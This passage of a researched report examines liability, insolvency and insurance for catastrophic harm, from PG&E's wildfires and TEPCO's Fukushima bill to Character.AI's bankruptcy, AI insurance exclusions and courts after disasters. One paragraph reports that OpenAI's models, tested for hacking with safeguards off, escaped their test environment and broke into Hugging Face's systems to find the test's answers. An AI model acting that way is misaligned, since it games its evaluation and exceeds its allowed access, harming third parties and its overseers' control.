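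The victims' trust therefore came to own 22.19 percent of the company whose fires had destroyed their homes. According to Courthouse News, it had also agreed not to sell so many shares at once that the price would fall. In mid-2021 the shares traded at about $10, and United Policyholders reported that they would have to reach about $14 for the trust to get its full $13.5 billion. Another large fire could have lowered the share price and reduced compensation for victims of the earlier fires. The trust sold its last shares in December 2023.

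The trust paid slowly. By the end of June 2021, more than two years after the Camp Fire of 2018, the worst of the fires, it had paid out $436 million. It paid 30 percent of each award at first and raised the share in steps as money came in, according to Fire Victim Trust's *About The Trust*. A family with a $400,000 award could collect $120,000 in 2021 and a total of $285,000 by the last payment. The trust scheduled that payment for 14 October 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire and eleven years after the earliest fire it covers.

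Victims finally received 71.25 percent of their awards. The Fire Victim Trust puts total awards at $19.57 billion, so the payments came to about $13.9 billion, slightly more than the $13.5 billion promised in the settlement. Victims were left short because PG&E had agreed to a fixed sum before anyone knew what the claims were worth. The PG&E shares in the settlement delayed their money but did not cause the shortfall. Even if the $13.5 billion had all arrived in cash on the first day, it would have covered only about 69 percent of the awards.

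PG&E's shareholders lost a lot of money because of the fires. The shares had traded at around $70 before October 2017. The company also pleaded guilty to more than 80 counts of involuntary manslaughter, according to the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2020), but none of its executives went to prison. The shareholders still kept a stake in the company, whereas a rival plan from PG&E's bondholders would have wiped out the value of the stock, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

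A deadline put pressure on victims to accept PG&E's plan. California had created a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay for future fires, and PG&E could join only if it got its plan approved by 30 June 2020, as KQED's *PG&E Exits Bankruptcy, Pays $5 Billion Into Wildfire Fund* explains. Victims who held out for better terms risked delaying their own payments and leaving PG&E outside the fund when the next fire came.

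PG&E's insolvency could not be met by switching off its lines, because millions of people needed the electricity, and the fires continued. By the end of 2025, PG&E had paid another $3.3 billion over three later fires, the first of which started in October 2019, while the company was still in bankruptcy. PG&E may have become more careful even so, because drought and heat also affect how many fires start and how far they spread.

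### Fukushima and unlimited liability

A 1961 Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable, with no cap, for the damage their reactors cause. It required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for each plant, about $1.5 billion at 2011 exchange rates. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

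In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the total cost of the Fukushima accident from ¥21.5 trillion to ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion. That is 195 times the required cover and about seven times TEPCO's market value before the accident. The estimate consists of ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥4 trillion for decontamination, ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors. The dismantling figure dates from 2016 and may well be too low. In July 2025 TEPCO set aside a further ¥903 billion just to prepare for removing the melted fuel.

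TEPCO should have gone bankrupt after the Fukushima accident, but an ordinary bankruptcy would have been bad for the victims, because Japanese law ranked the holders of the company's roughly ¥5 trillion in bonds ahead of people with compensation claims. Instead, the government created a public body in 2011 to give TEPCO whatever it needed to pay victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities repay the money over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of it.

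The rescue provided more compensation than any court could have collected from TEPCO alone. The company began provisional payments to evacuated households within weeks of the accident and had paid more than ¥11 trillion by 2025, including money for decontamination. Many evacuees have disputed the amounts, and some went to court for more. But TEPCO, unlike Manville and PG&E, was able to pay its victims.

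Unlimited liability seems to have made TEPCO little more cautious. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above its defences. Management asked for more study and built no new sea wall. As Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm predicts, a ¥23 trillion bill was hardly more of a threat than a ¥4 trillion one, because a firm can't lose more than its assets.

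Shareholders later sued TEPCO's managers, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, far more than they could pay. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, ruling that they could not have foreseen the disaster clearly enough to be required to shut the plant down. Also in 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives in a separate criminal case.

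### Why an expected rescue weakens deterrence

A rescue after a disaster helps the victims, but companies that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the next disaster. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

In the model of the judgment-proof firm, owners stand to lose *A*, the company's assets. Suppose they expect the state to step in and leave them with shares worth *R*. They now stand to lose only *A* − *R*, and they choose their spending on care, *x*, to minimise

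*x* + *p(x)(A − R)*.

The owners of the company with $200 billion in assets would pay $1.8 billion a year for a precaution that halves the 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because it saves them an expected $2 billion a year. If they think a rescue would leave them $50 billion, the precaution saves them only $1.5 billion a year, and they decline it.

Lenders also become less careful. They would normally charge a dangerous company more interest, but TEPCO's bondholders were repaid in full and on time, and investors who expect the same treatment will lend to a risky utility at almost the same rate as a safe one. The company therefore saves little interest by being careful.

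Governments could promise never to rescue a company, but companies would have good reason to doubt the promise. After Fukushima, the Japanese government had to either support TEPCO or risk leaving victims unpaid and disrupting the Tokyo region's electricity supply. Any government in that position will probably pay, whatever it said beforehand, so the companies that the public cannot do without have the most reason to expect a rescue. A frontier developer whose models ran hospitals, banks and government offices might become as indispensable as TEPCO, and it would have a financial reason to do so.

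The state can keep a service going without protecting the company's owners. In 2010 Japan Airlines went through a court-supervised reorganisation backed by public money. Its planes kept flying, but its shareholders lost everything and its banks wrote off a large part of their loans. The government could have treated TEPCO's investors similarly if it had first changed the law to put victims ahead of bondholders. TEPCO's shares still fell by more than 90 percent, so the rescue preserved some deterrence, though less than if shareholders had lost everything.

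### The product can outlive the company

Character.AI, which ran a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt and blamed the high cost of developing its product, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On that account, the lawsuits did not cause the bankruptcy.

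The company used a quicker route through Chapter 11, selling its assets so that creditors could share the money, rather than planning to recover and pay its debts out of future profits. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both sales need approval from a judge, who is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

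The two bids total about $52 million, roughly the debt the company reported. Bankruptcy costs will reduce that sum, and damages for deaths could add a great deal to the claims on it. The families will also have trouble pursuing their claims against the buyer, because Character.AI asked the court to let it sell "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer will get the models without the old lawsuits, and the families will have to seek compensation from the sale money, any insurance and any other defendants they can sue.

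The chatbots will keep running, and existing users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company says that the buyer will maintain its safety standards and that accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer. Some of the pressure for safeguards came from outside the lawsuits. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Jones urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether anyone should be allowed to buy them (*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026).

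Jones accepts that the court has a good reason to hurry, since delay reduces the value of the assets. Creditors, including the families, usually get more if a business is sold while it is still running. For most businesses, such a sale is also good for the public. But if the product caused the harm, the highest bidder will often be someone who wants to keep selling it. A trained AI model is especially easy to transfer, because it is a set of files that a new owner can run without the staff who made it.

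Insolvency therefore removes the company that victims could sue, but not necessarily the danger. The new owner would be liable for any harm its chatbots do from now on, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a company formed to make an acquisition may own little besides what it bought, which in this case sold for about $32 million.

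## What makes a risk uninsurable

A bankrupt company's victims can still collect in full if an insurer owes them the rest. Insurance could also restore the company's incentive to reduce the risk. If a company with $200 billion in assets caused a $1 trillion disaster, it could not pay $800 billion of the damage. An insurer that had promised to cover that amount would charge a lower premium if the company made the disaster less likely or smaller. But nobody will sell such a policy for the largest risks.

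### Why cover runs out

An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large, correlated or hard to price that no private insurer will cover it in full, though insurers will cover almost anything up to some amount. TEPCO, for example, had to arrange cover for its Fukushima plant, but only for about half a percent of what the accident eventually cost.

A risk can be uninsurable because the loss would exceed all the money insurers have. Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 trillion. The average loss is $20 billion a year, so an insurer could work out a fair premium, but it could not pay the claim if the disaster happened.

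In other cases insurers have enough money but cannot estimate the probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, and estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The fair yearly premium is then between $100,000 and $100 million. Hardly anyone will buy at $100 million. An insurer that charges $5 million will lose heavily if the higher estimates are right, and the companies most eager to buy will be those that privately know they are dangerous.

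A payout can also be worthless if nobody survives to receive it, or if survivors can't buy what they need. This happens to a lesser degree after hurricanes, when builders are scarce and the same payout repairs less of a house. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Even if that estimate were exact, insurance against extinction would protect nobody, because no one would be left to collect the payout.

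More capital would help insurers cover losses that are too large for them, and better data would help them price risks that are hard to estimate. Neither would help if the payout would be worthless to whoever received it.

### The standard test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria that the industry still uses to decide whether private insurers can cover a risk.

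| Criterion | What an insurer hopes to find |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst claim |
| Average loss | The typical claim is moderate and predictable |
| Frequency | Losses are common enough to reveal the odds |
| Information | The customer knows little that the insurer does not |
| Premium | The price covers the losses and customers can afford it |
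| Cover limits | The insurer can offer enough cover to be useful |
| Public policy | Cover does not reward conduct that society condemns |
| Law | The law permits the cover |

House fires do well on nearly all of these criteria, but risks from generative AI, which produces text, images or code, do badly. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, judged that these risks fail on maximum possible loss, average loss and information, raise serious difficulties on five other criteria, and clearly pass only one.

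*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) illustrates why the average loss from AI is hard to estimate. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 after its chatbot gave false information, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The largest of these losses is more than two million times the smallest. The comparison is a little unfair, since fraud, copyright and bad customer service are different risks and an insurer could price them separately. But insurers can estimate the usual cost of a warehouse fire from decades of claims, and they have no such record for any of these risks.

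A harder problem is that a company knows which model it uses, for what, and how carefully its staff check the results, while an insurer mostly does not. Once insured, the company may check less carefully, which is moral hazard. The riskiest companies may also be the most eager to buy insurance. There are hints of this in a survey summary from the Geneva Association, the insurers' research body that published the assessment by Jia and colleagues. Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a serious incident, tended to show more interest in cover. Allen adds that developers now restrict access to some of their most capable models, so insurers cannot test systems whose risks they would have to price.

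The assessment is about businesses that use AI. For a frontier developer, the worst possible loss is far larger.

### Ten thousand risks or one

Take 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of doing $1 million of harm. An insurer that covers them all expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the risks are independent, the total won't vary much. With *n* independent risks of probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of claims, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

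√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The standard deviation here is √99, or about 10 claims. Three standard deviations above the average of 100 is 130 claims, so an insurer with $130 million can pay every claim in more than 99.8 percent of years.

Now suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a single event that hits all 10,000 companies together. Each company is as risky as before, and the expected loss is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion.

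| | Independent risks | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim on each policy | 1% | 1% |
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | $90–110 million | nothing |
| Money needed to be safe | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per policy | about $10,100 | about $48,000 |

The premiums differ because investors want a return on money they might lose. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have to earn about 8 to 10 percent a year to satisfy their shareholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion*. The table assumes a return of 8 percent. Safe bonds provide 4 percent, and customers pay the other 4 percent through their premiums. That adds about $100 to each policy when the risks are independent and about $38,000 when they share a cause.

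A global reinsurer could charge less than $48,000, because the same capital can also back unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in Japan. This works as long as the shared loss is small compared with everything else the reinsurer covers.

Even a slight chance of a shared failure can ruin a pool. Suppose the 10,000 risks are independent except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that something strikes every company at once. That chance adds only $1 million to the expected loss, but if the event happened, an insurer with $130 million could pay 1.3 cents on the dollar. The insurer would still comfortably meet European rules, which require it to hold enough to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200. It is judgment-proof in the same way as the companies it insures, and its shareholders gain little by charging for a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance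 Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers.

### Saving for a bad year

Even if insurers price the common cause correctly, they may not sell the cover. In 1997 the economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued that the main difficulty with catastrophe insurance is timing. Insurers collect premiums steadily but must pay the losses all at once. An insurer that collected $100 million a year would need a century of premiums, ignoring interest, to pay for the $10 billion disaster, which might come in the second year. The insurer therefore needs a huge sum in easily sold assets from the start.

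Jaffee and Russell gave several reasons why American insurers avoid holding enough cash to pay for a catastrophe. Accounting rules did not let an insurer set money aside for a disaster that had not yet happened, and the tax authorities treated the unspent premiums as profit. A company with billions in cash also attracts buyers who want to take it over and spend the cash on something else. Raising the money after a disaster is also difficult, because new investors are reluctant to put money into a company that has just suffered a vast loss, especially if more claims may be coming.

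Their account explains why insurers tried to leave parts of Florida after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and California after the Northridge earthquake in 1994, even though frightened homeowners were more willing to pay. It fits today's hurricane market less well. Risk & Insurance puts reinsurers' return on equity at 14.1 percent in early 2026, well above what their investors require, and capital has flowed in. Investors can judge hurricane risks using decades of storm records and detailed computer models, but they have nothing comparable for AI.

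### Copies of one model

Doctors misread scans in different ways, but hospitals that use the same AI model may all misread the same kind of scan. Allen argues that a defect in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once, because companies have built the same few models into hiring, lending, health care and legal research. Even if an insurer spread its policies across every industry and country, its customers could all have losses at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

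Some AI errors behave much like the independent risks in the first column, and an insurer can pool the losses. For example, a chatbot that invents a legal precedent may do so only for a particular question, and only some of the time. The common-cause column applies to a flaw that many users trigger, an attack that works on every copy, or a faulty update that reaches all customers on the same day. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

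If the 10,000 companies split equally among four models that failed independently, the failure of one model would cost $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion. But developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share flaws.

If a frontier developer's AI system helped someone start a pandemic, every victim's claim could lead back to that company and might fall under a single liability policy. The pandemic would also bring claims on life, health and business interruption insurance, and reduce the value of the shares and bonds that insurers hold to pay those claims. Investment losses had a similar but smaller effect in early 2026, when reinsurers did well from their insurance business but their equity did not grow because markets fell after fighting broke out in the Middle East.

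### How much insurers could pay

American property-casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability but not life or health, had a combined surplus of $1.30 trillion in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). Surplus is what insurers own beyond what they already expect to owe. Aon puts the capital of the world's reinsurers at $790 billion. Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026) gives $800 billion, and a narrower count by the broker Gallagher Re, reported by Artemis, comes to $688 billion. Investors also hold more than $65 billion of catastrophe bonds, which pay well but lose investors their money if a specified disaster happens.

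The table compares these sums with the losses from three disasters. The second column converts each loss into an equivalent number of deaths, using the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. The other columns show how much of the loss each pool of money could cover if its owners spent all of it.

| Loss | Equivalent deaths | US property-casualty surplus | Global reinsurance capital | Catastrophe bonds |
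|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 70,000 | 100% | 79% | 6.5% |
| $10 trillion | 700,000 | 13% | 7.9% | 0.65% |

A $10 billion disaster is routine for the insurance industry as a whole. Insured losses from catastrophes in 2026 had passed $100 billion by early November (Willard 2026, *Insured catastrophe losses surpass $100bn in 2026*), and Verisk estimates an average of $171 billion a year.

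The insurance industry could not afford a $1 trillion disaster, although the three sums together appear just large enough to cover it. The sums overlap, because the American figure includes American reinsurers and the reinsurance figure includes money from catastrophe bonds. More importantly, the money already backs other policies. If American insurers spent $1 trillion of their surplus on one disaster, they would have little left for the next hurricane, and regulators would stop many of them from selling policies long before that point. Catastrophe bonds pay only for the disasters named in their contracts, mostly storms and earthquakes.

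The entire surplus of American insurers would cover only 13 percent of a $10 trillion loss. The amounts insurers are willing to risk on AI are much smaller than any in the table.

### What standard policies now leave out

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which pays if the business injures someone or damages their property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they might well have covered harm from it even though no insurer had charged for the risk. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now moving away from this "silent AI" cover, mostly by excluding harm from AI.

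The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk, writes the standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each one does:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
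- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

A business whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion would have to pay any damages itself if its chatbot contributed to a customer's death. If the policy had the CG 40 48 exclusion instead, it would still cover the death but not a libel.

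More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those that have asked state regulators for permission to use exclusions, and that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Insurers that get permission may not use it. AIG, for example, can now exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Some insurers have gone further than the ISO forms. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because of an unproven allegation in a lawsuit.

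In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with the safeguards switched off, and they escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers. They did little lasting damage, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and Allen reports that OpenAI had not agreed to Hugging Face's request for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen defences. Whether a victim's insurance covers such a break-in can depend on how the policy defines a "user", since an AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor.

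### The cover still on sale

A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for failures such as false answers and breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, and CFC added AI to seven of its products in June 2026.

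These sums are useful to a business whose chatbot misquotes a price, but at $14.2 million a death, $50 million would cover only three deaths. The largest known AI policy is OpenAI's. The company reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover through Aon, enough for 21 deaths, although Semafor notes that accounts of the figure differ. By comparison, large companies can buy several billion dollars of cover for risks that insurers understand well, such as damage to their buildings.

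In the model of the judgment-proof firm, a company with assets *A* and insurance *I* can pay at most *A* + *I*. For a small driller in Texas, *I* could be larger than *A*, which is why compulsory cover changed the industry. For a frontier developer, *I* is tiny compared with *A*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the cash Anthropic had before its stock market listing at about $131 billion, more than 400 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has. An insurer with $300 million at stake also has limited reason to spend much inspecting a developer's safety work.

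OpenAI and Anthropic have each reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can have tax advantages, but its money comes from the parent company, so it adds nothing to what victims can collect unless it buys reinsurance. Victims might also have to compete with other creditors for the parent's money. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and if it went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its suppliers could claim damages alongside the people it had harmed.

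Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to each customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the model's bad advice led to a malpractice suit against a small clinic that had paid $10,000 in that period, the clinic could recover at most $10,000 from OpenAI, and its own insurance may exclude claims involving AI. The contract does not bind an injured patient, who can still try to sue OpenAI directly.

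### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. In its section on risks, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", had the capacity to cover. The industry might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

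Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they were not warned. Anthropic's statement is therefore not an estimate of how likely such an incident is or how much it would cost. Still, companies rarely warn that their product might do more harm than all the world's insurers could pay for. Liability affects a company's behavior through what the company expects to pay, and Anthropic's managers evidently do not expect insurance to cover the worst case.

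Anthropic has already faced this problem on a small scale. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), its insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic could easily afford the difference, and the case involved no deaths.

### Is the market just young?

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialised market to grow as it did for cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches. On this view, excluding a risk from general policies is an early step towards insuring it through a separately priced product.

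The history of cyber insurance partly supports Abraham and Sharkey. The first policies, in the late 1990s, offered little cover. Insurers then removed digital risks from their standard policies while specialists learned to price them. Large breaches at Target, Equifax and other companies between 2013 and 2017 supplied the claims data, and American businesses now spend billions of dollars a year on cyber cover. AI insurance has begun in the same way, without government help. More than 90 percent of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed for the report by Jia and colleagues said they needed cover for AI risks. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about everyday losses such as those from wrong advice, faulty code and biased hiring.

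The cyber market is a less encouraging precedent for catastrophes. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. The market grew by covering breaches that strike one or a few companies at a time, while leaving out attacks that might disable a whole country. Insurers also learned what to charge from years of claims they could afford to pay, and they cannot learn to price a $10 trillion disaster that way.

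Cyber insurers also did little to make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and required little security. By routinely paying ransoms, insurers may even have helped finance more attacks. Allen replies that cyber insurers lacked shared data on incidents and any reliable way to inspect a customer's security, and that governments could provide both for AI. That might well improve the pricing of ordinary AI risks, but it would not increase the capital available for an extreme one.

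Terrorism is a better test for very large losses. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers withdrew, insurers began excluding terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. Congress intended the arrangement to last three years while the private market recovered, but has renewed it ever since. Businesses can buy terrorism cover again, but the government still shares the largest losses. This may be because private insurers still cannot bear the worst attacks alone, or because they have no reason to try while the government's help is so cheap.

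Trout, who works for AIUC and so has an interest in the market's growth, does not expect private insurers to solve the problem on their own. He thinks the most useful insurer for frontier AI would be a single specialist, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that insured the catastrophes other policies exclude. He doubts one will appear unless governments require developers to buy the cover.

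## Whether courts keep working after a disaster

Victims can collect from a company's assets or insurance only if a court can order payment and enforce the order. Writers on AI liability often mention that a large enough disaster could disable the courts too, but usually in a single sentence. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) warns of harm "so disruptive that the legal system is no longer functional". On AXRP, Weil put such harm in the same class as human extinction and losses too large to insure. But courts have kept working through a disaster that killed at least a third of a country's people, though they broke down in another that killed far fewer.

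Courts can fail to different degrees, which fall into four categories. In a delay, they stay open but take longer. In a suspension, they close temporarily and usually pause legal deadlines. In a replacement, the legislature takes over victims' claims or caps them, and the government decides how to compensate victims. In a collapse, too few judges, records or officials remain to hear a case or enforce a judgment. Only collapse fits Weil's description, but any of the four can lower what a company expects to pay.

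### Backlogs after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, but its courts never stopped altogether. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows that the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, held 24,276 trials in 2019 and 10,593 in 2020. The number of open cases rose from 38,341 to 57,378 during 2020 and had reached 80,829 by the end of June 2026. The Law Gazette reported that in 2025 one London court offered a trial date in October 2029. *UK Crown court backlog passes 80,000 cases in new high* (So, 2026) reports that the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, has since described the Crown Court as "on the brink of collapse".

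The pandemic explains only part of this increase. About 45 percent of the rise since 2019 came in 2020. The Crown Court has held more trials every year since 2022 than it did in 2019, but it also receives more cases, with 120,693 in 2025 compared with 102,487 in 2019.

Civil courts are a better guide to what would happen to damages claims. County courts in England and Wales entered 1.32 million judgments in 2019 and 727,000 in 2020, a fall of 45 percent, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). The number had risen to 1.20 million by 2025. Most of these judgments are for unpaid debts, and many lenders held off suing during the pandemic, so the fall probably overstates how much the courts slowed.

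Delay makes liability cheaper because a company can invest the money until it has to pay. If it can earn 8 percent a year, it needs to set aside only about $68 billion today to pay a $100 billion award in five years. Courts can cancel this saving by adding interest to the award, though their rate may be lower than the company's. A long wait also gives a company time to pay out its cash to shareholders. Courts can reverse some of these payments, but only if someone notices and sues.

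### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. It killed more than 1,800 people, and water from broken levees flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans. The ABA Journal's *What Did Katrina Teach Us?* reports that the storm disrupted about 25 courts and forced almost 9,000 lawyers to leave for at least 30 days. Some courts' files were under water. Catherine Kimball, then a justice of the state supreme court, recalled that lawyers knew they had a case in another city but not the date or the client.

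The most urgent civil problem was deadlines. Someone who files a claim too late normally loses it, even if the courthouse was flooded on the last day. Governor Kathleen Blanco suspended court deadlines, at first until 25 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice System Faces a Deluge of Challenges*. The state supreme court also declared a legal holiday throughout Louisiana, so that deadlines would not run while judges and lawyers worked out which cases the storm had affected (ABA Journal's *Picking Up the Pieces*). For months nobody was sure that the extensions were valid, so careful lawyers struggled to meet the original deadlines anyway, according to the American Inns of Court's *Lessons Learned from Hurricane Katrina*.

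Most courts had reopened by early November. Federal courts coped better because, after the attacks of September 2001, they had made plans to move to other courthouses. The federal trial court in New Orleans moved elsewhere in Louisiana, and the appeals court moved to Houston.

At least one company also paid for harm it did during the storm. Floodwater dislodged a tank at a Murphy Oil refinery just outside New Orleans, spilling about a million gallons of crude oil into a neighbourhood of some 1,800 homes. Residents sued, and in January 2007 a federal court in New Orleans approved a $330 million settlement. Their case moved faster than the PG&E fire victims' claims, even though California's courts had stayed open throughout.

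The criminal courts did much worse. Garrett and Tetlow (2006), in *Criminal Justice Collapse*, found that 8,000 people, most of them poor and accused of minor offences such as public drunkenness, stayed in prison for months. A retired judge told Boise State Public Radio (2025) that evacuated prisoners arrived in Alexandria, some 200 miles away, with no papers showing who they were or why they were in custody. More than six weeks after the storm, the local courts with authority to release the prisoners were still closed, according to Human Rights Watch (2005). Prison Legal News reported that one judge had thousands of cases involving poor defendants and only nine public defenders. In November, judges were hearing everything from traffic tickets to homicides in the unheated basement of a jail (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

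Garrett and Tetlow call this a collapse. Madeleine Landrieu, then a civil judge in New Orleans, told the ABA Journal that the judicial system was "not near collapse". Both descriptions are reasonable, because Landrieu's court handled civil rather than criminal cases. A claim for damages can survive a two-month pause if legal deadlines are suspended, but a person held in jail without a hearing during that pause loses two months of freedom.

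The courts' recovery depended on the disaster being local. Louisiana's lawyers could work from Houston or Lafayette, and its federal judges could borrow courtrooms. A disaster that struck every large city at once would leave lawyers and judges fewer places to work.

### When a government replaces lawsuits

Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover, about $1.5 billion for each hijacked plane. In the same law, the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in grants, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and created the public fund that paid bereaved families. Families who applied to the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines. Two months later Congress also limited the liability of other possible defendants, including aircraft makers, airports and the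 owners of the World Trade Center.

American courts were working normally, or nearly so, after the September 11 attacks. Congress limited the airlines' liability and created a compensation fund because claims over the deaths, injuries and destroyed buildings could have bankrupted airlines that the country needed. About 97 percent of the bereaved families chose the fund, which paid about $7 billion of taxpayers' money to families and injured people. Fewer than 100 families sued instead, and the last of them settled in 2011.

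It is unclear how much the airlines would have owed without the act. The hijackers caused the deaths, and a court would have had to decide whether careless security screening made the airlines liable too. The act could not have weakened airlines' incentive to spend on screening before the attacks, since nobody knew that Congress would pass it, but it could have done so afterward, once airlines knew what Congress had done.

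On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. In March 1985 India's parliament gave the national government the sole right to represent the victims. The government sued in New York, but in May 1986 an American judge ruled that the case belonged in India, where the government then sought $3.3 billion.

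On 14 February 1989 India's Supreme Court ordered Union Carbide to pay $470 million to settle all claims, a sum the company and the government had accepted. The victims had not agreed to the settlement. The court later defended it by citing their urgent need for money, but most of them waited until the 1990s or later for compensation. Indian authorities accepted about 574,000 claims, so the settlement came to roughly $820 per claim before interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to make the company's successors pay more.

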